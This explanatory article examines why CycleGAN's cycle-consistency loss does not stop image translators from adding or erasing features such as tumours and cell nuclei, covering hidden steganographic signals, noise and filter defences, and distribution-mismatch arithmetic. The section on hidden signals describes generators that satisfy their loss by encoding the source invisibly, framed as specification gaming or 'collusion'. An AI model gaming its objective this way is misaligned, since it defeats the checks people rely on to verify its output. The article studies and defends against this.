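# Phantom structures in GAN-based image translation: why cycle-consistency alone does not prevent hallucinated features

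## Unpaired image translation and the 2017 case for cycle-consistency

Image-to-image translation is the task of turning one kind of picture into another while keeping what the picture shows, such as turning a summer photograph into a winter one or one type of medical scan into another. Neural networks learn to do this from example images. In unpaired translation, the examples come as two separate collections, one from the source domain (the kind of image that goes in) and one from the target domain (the kind that should come out), with no record of which images match. CycleGAN, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2017, became the standard method for unpaired translation, and medical researchers soon adopted it.

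The method can add features that are absent from the source image. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained a CycleGAN to convert FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans. Both are types of magnetic resonance image (MRI), but they show the same tissue with different contrast. Every T1 training image showed a tumour, and the network produced a T1 scan with a tumour from the FLAIR scan of a healthy brain. A second network, whose T1 training images were all tumour-free, removed tumours from scans of patients who had them.

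The added tumour is a phantom structure, a feature in the output with no counterpart in the specimen or the source image. The erased one is an omitted structure, a feature of the source that the translation removes. Most medical authors call such errors hallucinations, though they disagree on what the word covers. *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), reports that some authors count only added tissue, while others also count removals. It adopts the narrower definition and classes a vanished lesion as a general error. *Hallucinations in medical devices*, by Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, treats plausibility as the defining feature of a hallucination. A radiologist recognises the streaks and distortions of a conventional scanner on sight, but may be unable to find every hallucinated feature without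 a reference image of the same patient.

In medical imaging, "phantom" can also mean a test object, which is unrelated to a phantom structure in a translated image. NIST, the US standards institute, lends out MRI phantoms, which are calibration objects for checking scanners. *Generation of multimodal realistic computational phantoms* uses CycleGANs to make digital test bodies look like real patients.

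### Why matched images are scarce

The obvious protection against an invented tumour is to train the network on paired images of the same specimen in both domains, correcting it whenever its output differs from the real target image. But the paired images must align almost pixel for pixel, and they are often impossible to make.

Well-matched image pairs are hard to obtain for virtual staining, which computes what tissue would look like under a chemical stain from an image taken without that stain. Pathologists usually stain one thin section of a tumour with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the standard dyes for nuclei and cytoplasm. They then apply immunohistochemistry (IHC), which uses antibodies to colour a particular protein, to the neighbouring section, as Klöckner, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) explain in *H&E to IHC virtual staining methods in breast cancer*. The two sections differ enough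 that researchers have designed a special loss for training on these inconsistent pairs, according to *Virtual immunohistochemistry for ER and PR prediction in breast cancer histopathology*. Mismatches can also arise when the same piece of tissue is imaged before and after staining. *Acetic acid enabled nuclear contrast enhancement in epi-mode quantitative phase imaging* reports that brain tissue visibly deforms during staining, even when the sample stays still under the microscope.

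Scans of living patients have the same problem. *Dosimetric evaluations using cycle-consistent generative adversarial network synthetic CT* uses a dataset that counts as paired, but its CT and MRI scans were taken on different machines, typically an hour apart. In the abdomen, bowel movement and gas change the anatomy between scans. *Abdominal synthetic CT generation for MR-only radiotherapy* reduced this mismatch by digitally warping the MRI towards the CT, but could not remove it. Deliberately scanning a patient twice adds radiation dose and positioning errors, as Kaji and Kida (2019) point out in *Overview of image-to-image translation by use of deep neural networks*. According to Klöckner and colleagues, training on pairs usually gives better results, but paired medical images are not commonly available.

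### What each loss compares

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to minimize a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. Because CycleGAN has no paired images to learn from, it uses two losses, and an optional third, that don't require them.

The adversarial loss comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. A generator G translates a source image x into an image G(x). A discriminator D_Y scores images between 0 and 1, with high scores for those it takes to be real members of the target domain Y. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, the paper that introduced CycleGAN, write the loss as

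$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(G(x)))]$$

where the symbol E stands for an average over the images named in its subscript. The first term is large when D_Y gives real target images high scores, and the second when it gives translated images low ones. Training adjusts D_Y to raise the sum and G to lower it. (In their experiments Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squares, which made training more stable and left the comparison as it was.) Their discriminator judges overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, so it responds to whether each part of an image looks right for the target domain. The source image is not among its inputs. A second generator F translates in the opposite direction, from Y to the source domain X, and has its own discriminator D_X and its own adversarial loss.

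The cycle-consistency loss sends an image through both generators and measures how far the result is from the start:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1] + \mathbb{E}_{y}[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1]$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels in two images. The full CycleGAN loss is the two adversarial losses plus λ times the cycle loss, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 10 in all their experiments.

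For two of their applications, turning Monet paintings into photographs and giving smartphone pictures of flowers a shallower focus, they also used an identity loss with half the weight of the cycle loss, that is, 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{identity}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\|G(y) - y\|_1] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\|F(x) - x\|_1]$$

This term hands each generator an image that already belongs to its output domain and penalises any change.

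Paired training permits a much more direct loss. In pix2pix, the system that Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) described in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, each x comes with its own true translation y, and the loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{L1}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\|y - G(x)\|_1]$$

with a weight of 100. Used alone, this term gives blurry images. Isola and colleagues therefore combined it with an adversarial loss, whose discriminator sees the source image alongside the output.

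| Loss | What it examines | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | G(x), as one of a collection | real target images in general |
| Cycle-consistency | F(G(x)) and G(F(y)) | x and y, the images that started each loop |
| Identity | G(y) and F(x) | y and x, the images that went in |
| L1 on paired data | G(x) | the true translation of x |

Only the term in the last row compares G(x) with the image it should match, and CycleGAN does not use that term. In the healthy brain example, x is the FLAIR scan and G(x) is the T1 scan with the added tumour. A realistic tumour does not raise the adversarial loss, and it lowers the loss if the T1 collection is full of tumours. The cycle loss is low as long as F turns G(x) back into x, which F can do by removing the tumour. The identity loss applies G only to T1 scans, so it does not involve G(x). None of these terms uses the patient's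 real T1 scan, the one image that would show the tumour to be false.

### The argument of Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues began their argument with a weakness of the adversarial loss, which is that infinitely many mappings produce the same distribution of outputs. A network with enough capacity could assign the source images to target images in any random order and still match the target collection perfectly. In practice, they met a cruder failure, mode collapse, in which the generator gives the same output for every input. Isola and colleagues had seen nearly the same failure when they hid the source image from their discriminator.

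To narrow the choice, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the two domains have some underlying relationship, for example that they are two renderings of the same scenes. They then drew an analogy with language translation, where a sentence translated from English into French and back should match the original. In the same way, G and F should be inverses of each other, and each should be a bijection, pairing every source image with exactly one target image and vice versa. Mode collapse breaks this rule because F cannot recover a thousand different inputs from a single output. Any translation that discards what the source image showed breaks it too. The approach also needs no predefined measure of how similar an input and its output should look, which let Zhu and colleagues apply one method to horses, maps and paintings. They claimed only that the cycle loss would "further reduce the space of possible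 mapping functions", not that it would leave only the right one.

Zhu and colleagues' best evidence comes from Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs paired with maps that label every pixel as road, tree, car and so on. They ignored the pairing in training and used it afterwards to score the results. For translation from photographs to label maps, they measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, where 1 would be perfect. The adversarial loss alone scored 0.07 and the cycle loss alone 0.02. The two together reached 0.16, while pix2pix, trained with pairs, reached 0.32. In the other direction the cycle loss added less, raising the overlap from 0.08 to 0.11. On this dataset the cycle loss did improve the match between input and output, as the argument predicts, though paired training did much better. But an average over all pixels and classes is poorly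 suited to finding phantom structures, since one small invented object barely changes it. Zhu and colleagues also showed people a real and a generated image and asked them to pick the real one. CycleGAN fooled them on about a quarter of trials for maps and aerial photographs, and no rival unpaired method reached 3%. This test measures realism, so it would miss a phantom structure that looks real.

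The same paper also reports failures. The network hardly changed the picture when the task was to turn dogs into cats. It mishandled a photograph of a man on horseback, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to a training set without riders. In the street scenes it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and they thought this kind of ambiguity might be impossible to resolve without some labelled data. The most telling failure came from the Monet experiment, where the generator, without the identity loss, often turned daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset. They explained that the sunset version may satisfy the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses just as well as a faithful one. They treated this as a problem of tint and added the identity loss to fix it, but their explanation is not specific to colour.

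Later authors often made stronger claims for cycle-consistency than Zhu and colleagues had. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) states that the adversarial loss cannot determine which MRI belongs to a given CT scan, and that the cycle term "resolves this ambiguity". Kaji and Kida had already warned medical readers in 2019 that the cycle loss does not guarantee that content is preserved, and that tumours can appear where there are none.

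An intermediate view is that the cycle loss at least limits invention. According to Wang and Lin (2018), in *CycleGAN with Better Cycles*, it prevents "excessive hallucinations" because these destroy information about the source and so raise the cycle loss. A network they trained to turn zebras into horses copied its input almost unchanged by the third of 200 passes through the training data, and had learned to recolour yellow grass as green by the tenth. When they loosened the cycle loss, the pictures generally looked more realistic, but in some cases zebra texture spread into the background around the horse. These few pictures from one dataset support this view, but the argument covers only changes that destroy information about the source. Replacing the whole scene does so, but a generator can add a single object without losing the source, provided that F can take the object out again.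 Wang and Lin also recorded an early stage of training in which the two generators inverted the colours of every image, each undoing the other, which kept the cycle loss low while the output looked nothing like a real photograph.

### The one-to-one assumption

Kim, Cha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Discover Cross-Domain Relations with Generative Adversarial Networks*, published a very similar method, DiscoGAN, at the same time as CycleGAN. They explicitly required the relation between two domains to be one-to-one, and held that two adversarial losses and two reconstruction losses achieve this. One experiment used computer renderings of cars seen from angles between −75° and 75°, split into two groups that served as the two domains. The angle of each translated car closely followed the angle of the input, but with the sign reversed, so the cars came out as mirror images. With faces,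 the network sometimes kept the direction and sometimes flipped it. Kim and colleagues counted the car result as a success because the network had learned that the angles were related. The reversal is one-to-one and F can undo it exactly, but the translation is still wrong for anyone who needs to know which way the car was facing.

There may also be no one-to-one correspondence between the two domains. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (Park, Efros and colleagues, 2020), which shares three of its four authors with the CycleGAN paper, calls the assumption of such a correspondence "often too restrictive" and notes that perfect reconstruction is hard when one domain holds more information than the other. *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026) says the cycle loss preserves the essential structure of the source,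 but that the strict bijection it implies often fails for images of neighbouring tissue sections. Granstedt and colleagues advise against using generative models to translate between positron emission tomography (PET) and CT at all, because the two rest on such different physics that training data cannot fix a unique mapping from one to the other.

Even where a sound correspondence exists, the argument depends on the network carrying it in what people can see. Back-translation is a fair check on a human translator because the second translator has only the French sentence to work from. If someone had pencilled the English original in the margin, the translation would pass the check however bad the French was. Wang and Lin described a similar problem in a network that turns photographs of shoes into line drawings. A line drawing doesn't visibly show a boot's colour, but the cycle loss stays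 high unless F gets the colour right, so G has to encode it in the drawing, possibly too faintly for anyone to notice.

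## How a hidden signal satisfies the cycle loss (December 2017)

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found a hidden signal in CycleGAN's own outputs. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. They trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs (the source domain) and 1,000 street maps (the target domain) for 500 epochs, or passes through the training images. When they gave it a photograph from outside the training set, G turned the photograph into a map, and F turned the map back into a photograph almost identical to the original.

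Chu and colleagues found that, for nearly every photograph they tried, the reconstruction contained details that were not visible in the generated map. In one example, the original showed a pattern of black dots on a white roof, and the reconstruction had the same dots in the same places, although the map showed only plain grey there. They saw the same effect with other datasets. When they zoomed in on areas of the generated map that looked uniform and boosted the local contrast, they found a fine texture that did not appear in a real map given the same treatment.

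### Tests of the signal

To find out what kind of pattern carried the information, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the map before F processed it, and measured how far the reconstruction moved:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|F(G(x) + z) - F(G(x))\|_1$$

They averaged V over 50 photographs while varying the noise's amplitude and its spatial correlation, meaning how similar the noise is in neighbouring pixels. V came close to its maximum at an amplitude of 3/256, or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, a change too small to see. V dropped quickly as spatial correlation increased, reaching its minimum once the correlation parameter was 2. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel therefore ruined the reconstruction, while smoother noise hardly affected it. This suggests that F relied mostly on faint pixel-level detail and much less on the broad shapes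 and colours that a person would recognise as the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction.

In another test, Chu and colleagues edited a photograph by pasting a tree onto a grass field in two different positions. They translated both versions into maps and subtracted the original map from each, which gave two faint difference patterns, Δ′ and Δ″. When they added both patterns to the original map, F produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected artefacts. F therefore behaved almost linearly for small changes, with each pattern adding its own feature to the photograph. Each pattern extended far beyond the position of its tree, yet the tree came back even when they masked out the distant pixels. Adding the same pattern to an entirely different map did not reliably produce a tree.

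The last test dispensed with G altogether. Chu and colleagues chose a photograph x* and an unrelated map y₀, and searched for a map that F would turn into that photograph:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|F(y) - x^*\|$$

The search started at y₀ and changed its pixels step by step to reduce the error, ending at a map that looked the same as y₀ but from which F produced x*. Almost any starting map would work. F can therefore produce any photograph from what looks like the same map, depending on a pattern that nobody can see.

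### Why training arrives at this solution

An aerial photograph contains far more information than a street map, so many photographs, with different roof colours and trees, correspond to the same correct map. If G output only that map, F could not reliably reconstruct those details, and the cycle loss would stay well above zero however long training went on. Anything in G(x) that helps F reconstruct the photograph more accurately reduces the loss.

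Training calculates how a small change to each pixel of G(x) would alter the reconstruction error, then adjusts G to reduce that error. Neural networks are often highly sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their input, and researchers call inputs altered this way adversarial examples. Chu and colleagues pointed out that the cycle loss has nearly the same form as the objective in their search for y*. CycleGAN's training amounts to a continual search for adversarial examples, in which G produces them and F is the target. The target network in an ordinary attack is fixed or trained to resist, but CycleGAN trains F to reduce the same loss as G, so F becomes more responsive to the faint patterns. Consistent with this, the change needed to make a convincing crafted map shrank as training progressed.

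A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Moving each one up or down by a single brightness level could in principle encode a hidden signal of 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes, about the size of a small compressed photograph.

The discriminator should prevent this, since real maps have no such texture. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) attribute the discriminator's failure to the lack of paired examples. It never receives a real and a generated map of the same place, so it cannot isolate the faint pattern by comparing them. It has to learn what maps look like in general, and a deviation of a few brightness levels is easy to miss amid the ordinary variation among maps.

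Chu and colleagues attributed the hidden signal to the unequal information in the two domains. That inequality makes a hidden signal necessary for a low cycle loss, but training can produce one even when the translation has a natural one-to-one answer. Bashkirova and colleagues also trained a CycleGAN to replace one computer-rendered actor with another in the same pose, against the same background and under the same lighting. The reconstructions were again sensitive to faint noise, about six times as sensitive as those of a network trained with noise.

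In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases where AI systems met their stated objective in unintended ways, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the maps experiment as collusion between networks. The word fits the outcome, though it happens only because both generators are trained to lower one shared loss. They also write that the generator hides a blueprint of the photograph instead of learning the intended translation, which goes further than the 2017 evidence. Chu and colleagues found the generated maps realistic but did not score them against the true maps. Their tests showed that F could ignore the visible map, but not how often the visible map was wrong.

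### What a low cycle error shows

The output can be treated as the sum of two layers, G(x) = v(x) + s(x), where v is the content that people see and s is the faint signal. If F rebuilds x from s alone, the cycle loss is near zero whatever v contains. A low cycle error then shows only that the source image can be recovered from the output, and the visible content may still be wrong. The only remaining constraint on v is the adversarial loss, which favors content typical of the target domain. A phantom structure can appear in v while s encodes its absence from the source, and a real structure can be missing from v while s encodes its position.

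Bashkirova and colleagues trained networks to turn frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into label maps. In one frame, CycleGAN labelled a car partly as building and partly as tree, yet F still rebuilt the car perfectly. A reconstruction based only on visible features should be no better than the translation it starts from. But Bashkirova and colleagues found almost perfect reconstructions whether or not the translation was accurate, both with CycleGAN and with two related methods, UNIT and MUNIT.

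Face editing provides evidence that the hidden signal can override the visible picture. Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, examined StarGAN, in which a single generator both makes and reverses every requested change. When they used it to add glasses to a face, wrinkles and moles disappeared, but nearly all of them came back when they used it to remove the glasses. When they gave the generator an edited face and requested a different change, it tended to output the original photograph, so it had restored the picture from the hidden signal instead of making the requested change.

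### Attempts to remove the signal

Noise that destroys the signal after training can also discourage it during training. Bashkirova and colleagues, who call the phenomenon a self-adversarial attack, added low-amplitude Gaussian noise n to every translated image before the return trip, which changes the cycle loss to

$$\|F(G(x) + n) - x\|_1$$

A faint hidden signal no longer survives intact, so encoding one does less to reduce G's cycle loss. As an alternative, they proposed a guess discriminator, an extra network that receives the source image and its reconstruction in random order and has to identify the reconstruction. Unlike the ordinary discriminator, it at least compares two images of the same content.

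They also devised two measures of the hidden signal. The honesty gap is the increase in reconstruction error when they replaced each pixel of a generated label map with the nearest colour used in real label maps, which removes faint variation. Sensitivity is the total change in the reconstruction as the added noise grows from zero to an amplitude of 0.2. The overlap in the game-frame results below is the measure that Zhu and colleagues used for Cityscapes.

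| Method | Overlap with true labels | Honesty gap | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.157 | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 0.167 | 9.2 | 94 |
| CycleGAN with guess discriminator | 0.169 | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 0.044 | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 0.084 | 2.5 | 245 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.337 | – | – |

The noise defence cut the honesty gap by two thirds, but the overlap rose by only 0.01 and stayed at half the level of paired training. MUNIT had the smallest gap and roughly half the overlap of plain CycleGAN, so an honest reconstruction can accompany a poor translation. Bashkirova and colleagues also lowered the weight of the cycle loss when they used either defence on this dataset, which may also have contributed to the differences. On aerial photographs and maps they left the weight unchanged for the noise defence, and the gain was similar,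 from 0.175 to 0.187.

Other groups tried different ways to block the signal between the generators. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, inserted a denoising network. They found that the resulting day-to-night images were better training data for a segmentation network, which labels each pixel by the object it belongs to. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, reported that the hidden signal appeared as watermarks in the label maps and largely prevented their network from learning. They too injected noise. Chu and colleagues had instead suggested giving the map a fourth channel to carry the extra information openly.

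Gao and colleagues tried blurring, flipping, rotating and shifting the colours of the edited faces before translating them back, but the generator still satisfied the cycle loss without drawing the missing detail. This is unsurprising for flips and rotations, which move a faint pattern without erasing it. Adding noise weakened the signal, but the faces still lacked detail. The amount of noise also has to suit the task. Noise of three brightness levels was enough for the maps of Chu and colleagues, whereas on the game frames the reconstruction error levelled off only at about ten.

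### Missing nuclei and wrong labels

The hidden signal does measurable harm when the images are used as data. Utz, Weise and colleagues studied it in fluorescence microscopy in *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023). Training a network to find cell nuclei takes many images in which an expert has outlined every nucleus. A popular shortcut is to generate the images from the outlines. A program draws random ellipses as a mask, and a CycleGAN turns the mask into a realistic microscope image, so the mask already provides the labels. Here the masks are the source domain and the microscope images are the target domain.

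The plain CycleGAN left out nuclei. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, yet F rebuilt the whole mask of many ellipses almost perfectly. Utz and colleagues suggest that the discriminator has little effect because a microscope image with a few nuclei missing looks just as real. The labels for such an image wrongly mark nuclei that it doesn't show.

Their remedy was a filter based on the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses. The transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and the filter set the finest half to zero before F received the image. The filter applied only to the cycle loss, so the discriminator still received the full output. They compared this filter with a plain CycleGAN, the denoiser of Porav and colleagues, and the Gaussian noise of Löhdefink and Fingscheidt. Each variant produced 1,500 images. They used the reconstructed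 masks F(G(x)) as labels instead of the original ellipses, reasoning that without a hidden signal the reconstructed mask should match what the image shows. They then trained StarDist, a standard network for finding nuclei, on each synthetic set and tested it on 53 real images from the 2018 Data Science Bowl, a public competition.

The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent. Precision is the share of reported nuclei that are real, recall is the share of real nuclei that StarDist found, and F1 combines the two. The loose criterion accepts a detection whose overlap with the true outline is at least 0.5, and the strict one requires 0.75.

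| Training images from | Precision, loose | Recall, loose | F1, loose | Precision, strict | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CycleGAN | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 49.9 | 43.3 |
| With frequency filter | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 67.4 |
| With denoiser | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 62.4 |
| With Gaussian noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 67.7 | 44.5 |

On the loose criterion, the filter improved precision but not recall. That fits the diagnosis, because labels on empty background would train StarDist to report nuclei where there are none. On the strict criterion, recall also rose, from 40.2 to 55.6. The denoiser had a slightly better loose F1 score than the filter, although it left some of the signal. Gaussian noise made training unstable, and its F1 scores varied widely between runs. On a second dataset, whose images all came from one experiment and looked much more alike, the filter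 raised the F1 score only from 92.1 to 94.1 on the loose criterion and from 77.3 to 85.7 on the strict one. Utz and colleagues think the simpler images led to less hiding even without the filter.

All four variants still produced images that differed from the original mask. The difference was largest with Gaussian noise, even though Utz and colleagues judged that the noise had successfully removed the signal. The filter made the reconstructed mask match the generated image, but the generated image still didn't match the source. This is acceptable for synthetic training data, where the labels only need to describe the generated image, but a doctor who has a patient's scan translated needs the output to match the source.

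### Why invention can continue without the signal

Once the signal is gone, the cycle loss depends on visible content again, so omitting a nucleus raises the loss because F cannot restore it. But the unchanged adversarial loss still rewards G for adding whatever target images usually contain. In the paper introducing *StegoGAN*, a method that uses the hidden signal, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) attribute invented objects to this pressure.

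F also does not always need a hidden signal to undo an addition. If no source scan shows a tumour and every target scan does, F can remove any tumour it receives. The loop that starts from a target image y is harder, because the healthy-looking scan F(y) no longer shows where the tumour was. Without a hidden signal, G cannot put the tumour back in the right place, but it can still add one somewhere, and the discriminator penalises scans without a tumour.

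*Self Adversarial Attack as an Augmentation Method for Immunohistochemical Stainings* (2021) reports this behaviour in kidney tissue. The researchers trained CycleGANs to translate between PAS, a routine kidney stain, and two antibody stains, one for immune cells called macrophages and one for the lining of blood vessels. PAS does not specifically show either. When the network translated a macrophage-stained image into PAS and back, the macrophages reappeared in their original places. When the researchers added noise to the intermediate PAS image, macrophages still appeared, but in different, equally plausible places. Fresh noise of the same strength moved them again, while the underlying tissue stayed the same. According to the paper, an image without macrophages would be valid, but the discriminator could easily recognise it as generated, so training pushes the generator to add some. The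 experiment shows that the hidden signal determined where the macrophages went, and that they appeared even when it was disrupted. It does not show what a network trained with noise would do, because the researchers added the noise only after training.

The information used to reconstruct the input can also be visible in the translated image. Bashkirova and colleagues tested their guess-discriminator network on a green and white truck, a colour scheme absent from its training images. The network wrongly labelled the green parts as vegetation and the white parts as building, but F still produced a rough likeness of the truck from this label map.

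## Tumours added to and removed from brain scans (2018)

The adversarial loss rewards a generator for showing tumours as often as they appear in the target images. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect by varying the share of target images that contained a tumour. The healthy brain acquired a tumour when that share was highest, and the patients' tumours disappeared when it was lowest.

### Thirty-three networks

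The scans were simulated and came from BRATS2013, a public benchmark for programs that outline brain tumours. The tumours are easy to see, and every FLAIR slice has a T1 slice of the same brain that serves as the correct translation. Cohen and colleagues took 1,700 slices, half with tumours, and set aside 300 for testing. They built training sets from the other 1,400, varying the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained 33 networks, one for each combination of the eleven shares and three losses.

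One loss was CycleGAN's. Another was a conditional GAN, the adversarial half of pix2pix, whose discriminator also receives the source image x:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(y,x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1-D(G(x),x))]$$

where y is the true T1 slice of the brain in x. The last was the other half of pix2pix, the L1 loss, used alone.

The training conditions also differed. For CycleGAN, half of the source images had tumours, whatever the share in the target set. The other two losses need paired scans, and a brain with a tumour has it in both, so their source and target sets always had the same share of images with tumours. Because only CycleGAN was trained on mismatched sets, the experiment cannot rank the three losses under equal conditions. The paired losses cannot be tested with this mismatch, because pairing prevents it.

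A small neural network took the place of a doctor and classified each translated test slice as healthy or tumorous. Its accuracy on the test set was 80%. Cohen and colleagues also computed the average pixel difference between each translated slice and the true T1 slice.

### What happened under each loss

With CycleGAN, the classifier found tumours in more of the translated slices as the tumour share of the target set increased. This change was larger than with any of the other losses. The published examples show the same source slice translated by networks trained with increasing tumour shares, and a tumour gradually appears and grows across them.

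The classifier's results varied less for the conditional GAN, but the GAN's pixel error changed with the share of tumour images in the training data, and the tumours in its output also grew. According to Cohen and colleagues, a discriminator can devote more of its capacity to a feature that is common in the training images, so the mix of images can affect a translation even when every image is paired with its true counterpart.

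The classifier's counts don't capture changes in a tumour's appearance. It labelled some tumour slices as tumorous after translation by all 33 networks, but the tumours in them faded at low shares and swelled at high ones. A radiologist measuring such a tumour would get the wrong size even though the diagnosis was right.

L1 gave the most consistent results, except that it could not translate tumours in the test slices when no training image had a tumour. When every training image had one, it still translated healthy slices well. Cohen and colleagues think this is because a slice with a tumour also contains plenty of healthy tissue to learn from.

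The L1 loss helps explain this steadiness. For a given source pattern, the prediction that minimises the average absolute error is the median of the target values paired with that pattern in training. If tumour tissue looks distinctive in FLAIR, its median T1 value hardly depends on whether 10% or 90% of the slices contain a tumour, but at 0% there are no tumour values from which to take a median.

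### How many tumours a mismatch forces

A simple count gives the minimum number of errors. Let a share p of the source images and a share q of the target images have tumours. In translation, a share a of all images change from healthy to tumorous, and a share r change from tumorous to healthy. The tumour share of the outputs is then p + a − r. If the outputs match the target distribution perfectly, that share equals q, so

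$$a - r = q - p$$

Because r cannot be negative, a is at least q − p whenever q exceeds p. These phantom tumours all fall on healthy images, which make up 1 − p of the source, so the fraction of healthy images affected is at least

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, at least 30% of all images must gain a tumour, which is 60% of the healthy ones.

When p exceeds q, the same equation gives r ≥ p − q, so at least (p − q)/p of the images with tumours must lose them. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, the minimum is again 30% of all images, which is 60% of those with tumours. The table applies this calculation to the CycleGAN experiment, where p was 0.5 throughout training.

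| Tumour share of target set | Healthy images that must gain a tumour | Tumour images that must lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | all |
| 20% | none | at least 60% |
| 50% | none | none |
| 80% | at least 60% | none |
| 100% | all | none |

These figures are minimums. At 50% a faithful translation is possible, but a generator that added a tumour to every healthy brain and removed every existing one would match the target share equally well. A real GAN matches its target only approximately, and if the tumour share of its outputs stops short of q, the minimum shrinks by the same amount.

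A small mismatch can still matter when a disease is rare. Suppose 1% of source images and 3% of target images show it. Matching the target distribution perfectly then requires adding a phantom to only about 2% of the healthy images. But 3% of the outputs show the disease and at most 1% can be genuine, so at least two of every three positive images are false.

The same problem occurs with other kinds of images. Bińkowski, Hjelm and Courville (2019), in *Batch weight for domain adaptation with mass shift*, proposed a translation method for collections whose classes occur at different rates. One of their tests translated outline drawings into photographs. Shoes made up 26% of the drawings and 90% of the photographs, and the rest were handbags. By the count above, perfect matching would turn at least 86% of the handbag drawings into shoes. MUNIT, the established method they used for comparison,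 often turned handbags into shoes.

A related limit exists in domain adaptation, where researchers train a classifier on labelled images from one domain and use it on unlabelled images from another. A common approach trains the network until its internal features have the same distribution in both domains. If they match exactly, the classifier predicts tumours at one rate s in both. It must then be wrong on at least |s − p| of the images in one domain and |s − q| in the other, so the two error rates add up to at least |q − p|. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a limit of this kind that also covers imperfect matching. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes:

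$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \geq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{D_{labels}} - \sqrt{D_{features}}\right)^2$$

The left side is the sum of the error rates in the source and target domains. Each D is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The inequality holds when the labels differ between the domains at least as much as the features do. Under that condition, making the features more alike raises the minimum error.

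### Why the cycle loss need not object

Nothing in the cycle loss counts tumours. Two imaginary pairs of generators show the consequence, again with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8.

The first pair translates every scan faithfully in both directions, so its cycle loss is zero. But only half of its T1 outputs have tumours, against 80% of the real T1 scans, so a discriminator can use the presence of a tumour to help distinguish real scans from outputs. Its best score is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, for an image with a tumour, and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29, for one without. In the logarithmic form of the adversarial loss, these scores give a value of −1.285, whereas a perfect match would give −1.386. The generator is trained to minimise this value, so the faithful pair does 0.10 worse than a perfect match.

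In the second pair, G adds a tumour to 60% of the healthy scans, and F removes exactly those tumours and leaves all others in place. Now 80% of G's outputs have tumours, as in the target domain. When F is applied to target images, it removes tumours from 30% of all the images, leaving half with tumours, as in the source domain. Neither discriminator can then use the frequency of tumours to distinguish generated images from real ones. Applying both mappings still recovers each original scan, so the cycle loss is zero here too. The full CycleGAN loss is therefore lower for the pair that adds and removes tumours.

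This solution works only if F can tell an added tumour from a genuine one and G can restore a tumour that F has removed. The cue could be the tumour's position or shape, the surrounding anatomy, or a hidden signal of the kind Chu and colleagues found. If the cue is unreliable, the cycle loss rises, and the outcome depends on how training balances it against the adversarial losses. The rising tumour counts in the CycleGAN experiment suggest that the balance favoured the adversarial losses.

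### How far the evidence reaches

Simulated tumours are simpler than real ones because the program places them in otherwise healthy brains, whereas the disease can alter a patient's whole brain. *The Multimodal Brain Tumor Image Segmentation Benchmark (BRATS)* (2015) lists 65 simulated scans, so many of the 1,700 slices must come from the same brains. Cohen and colleagues do not report whether they used different brains for training and testing. Overlap would make the translations look better than they are, but would be unlikely to produce a trend that follows the tumour share. In 2024 Wu and colleagues adapted the design to the larger and more varied BraTS 2018 collection, where CycleGAN again added tumours to healthy brains.

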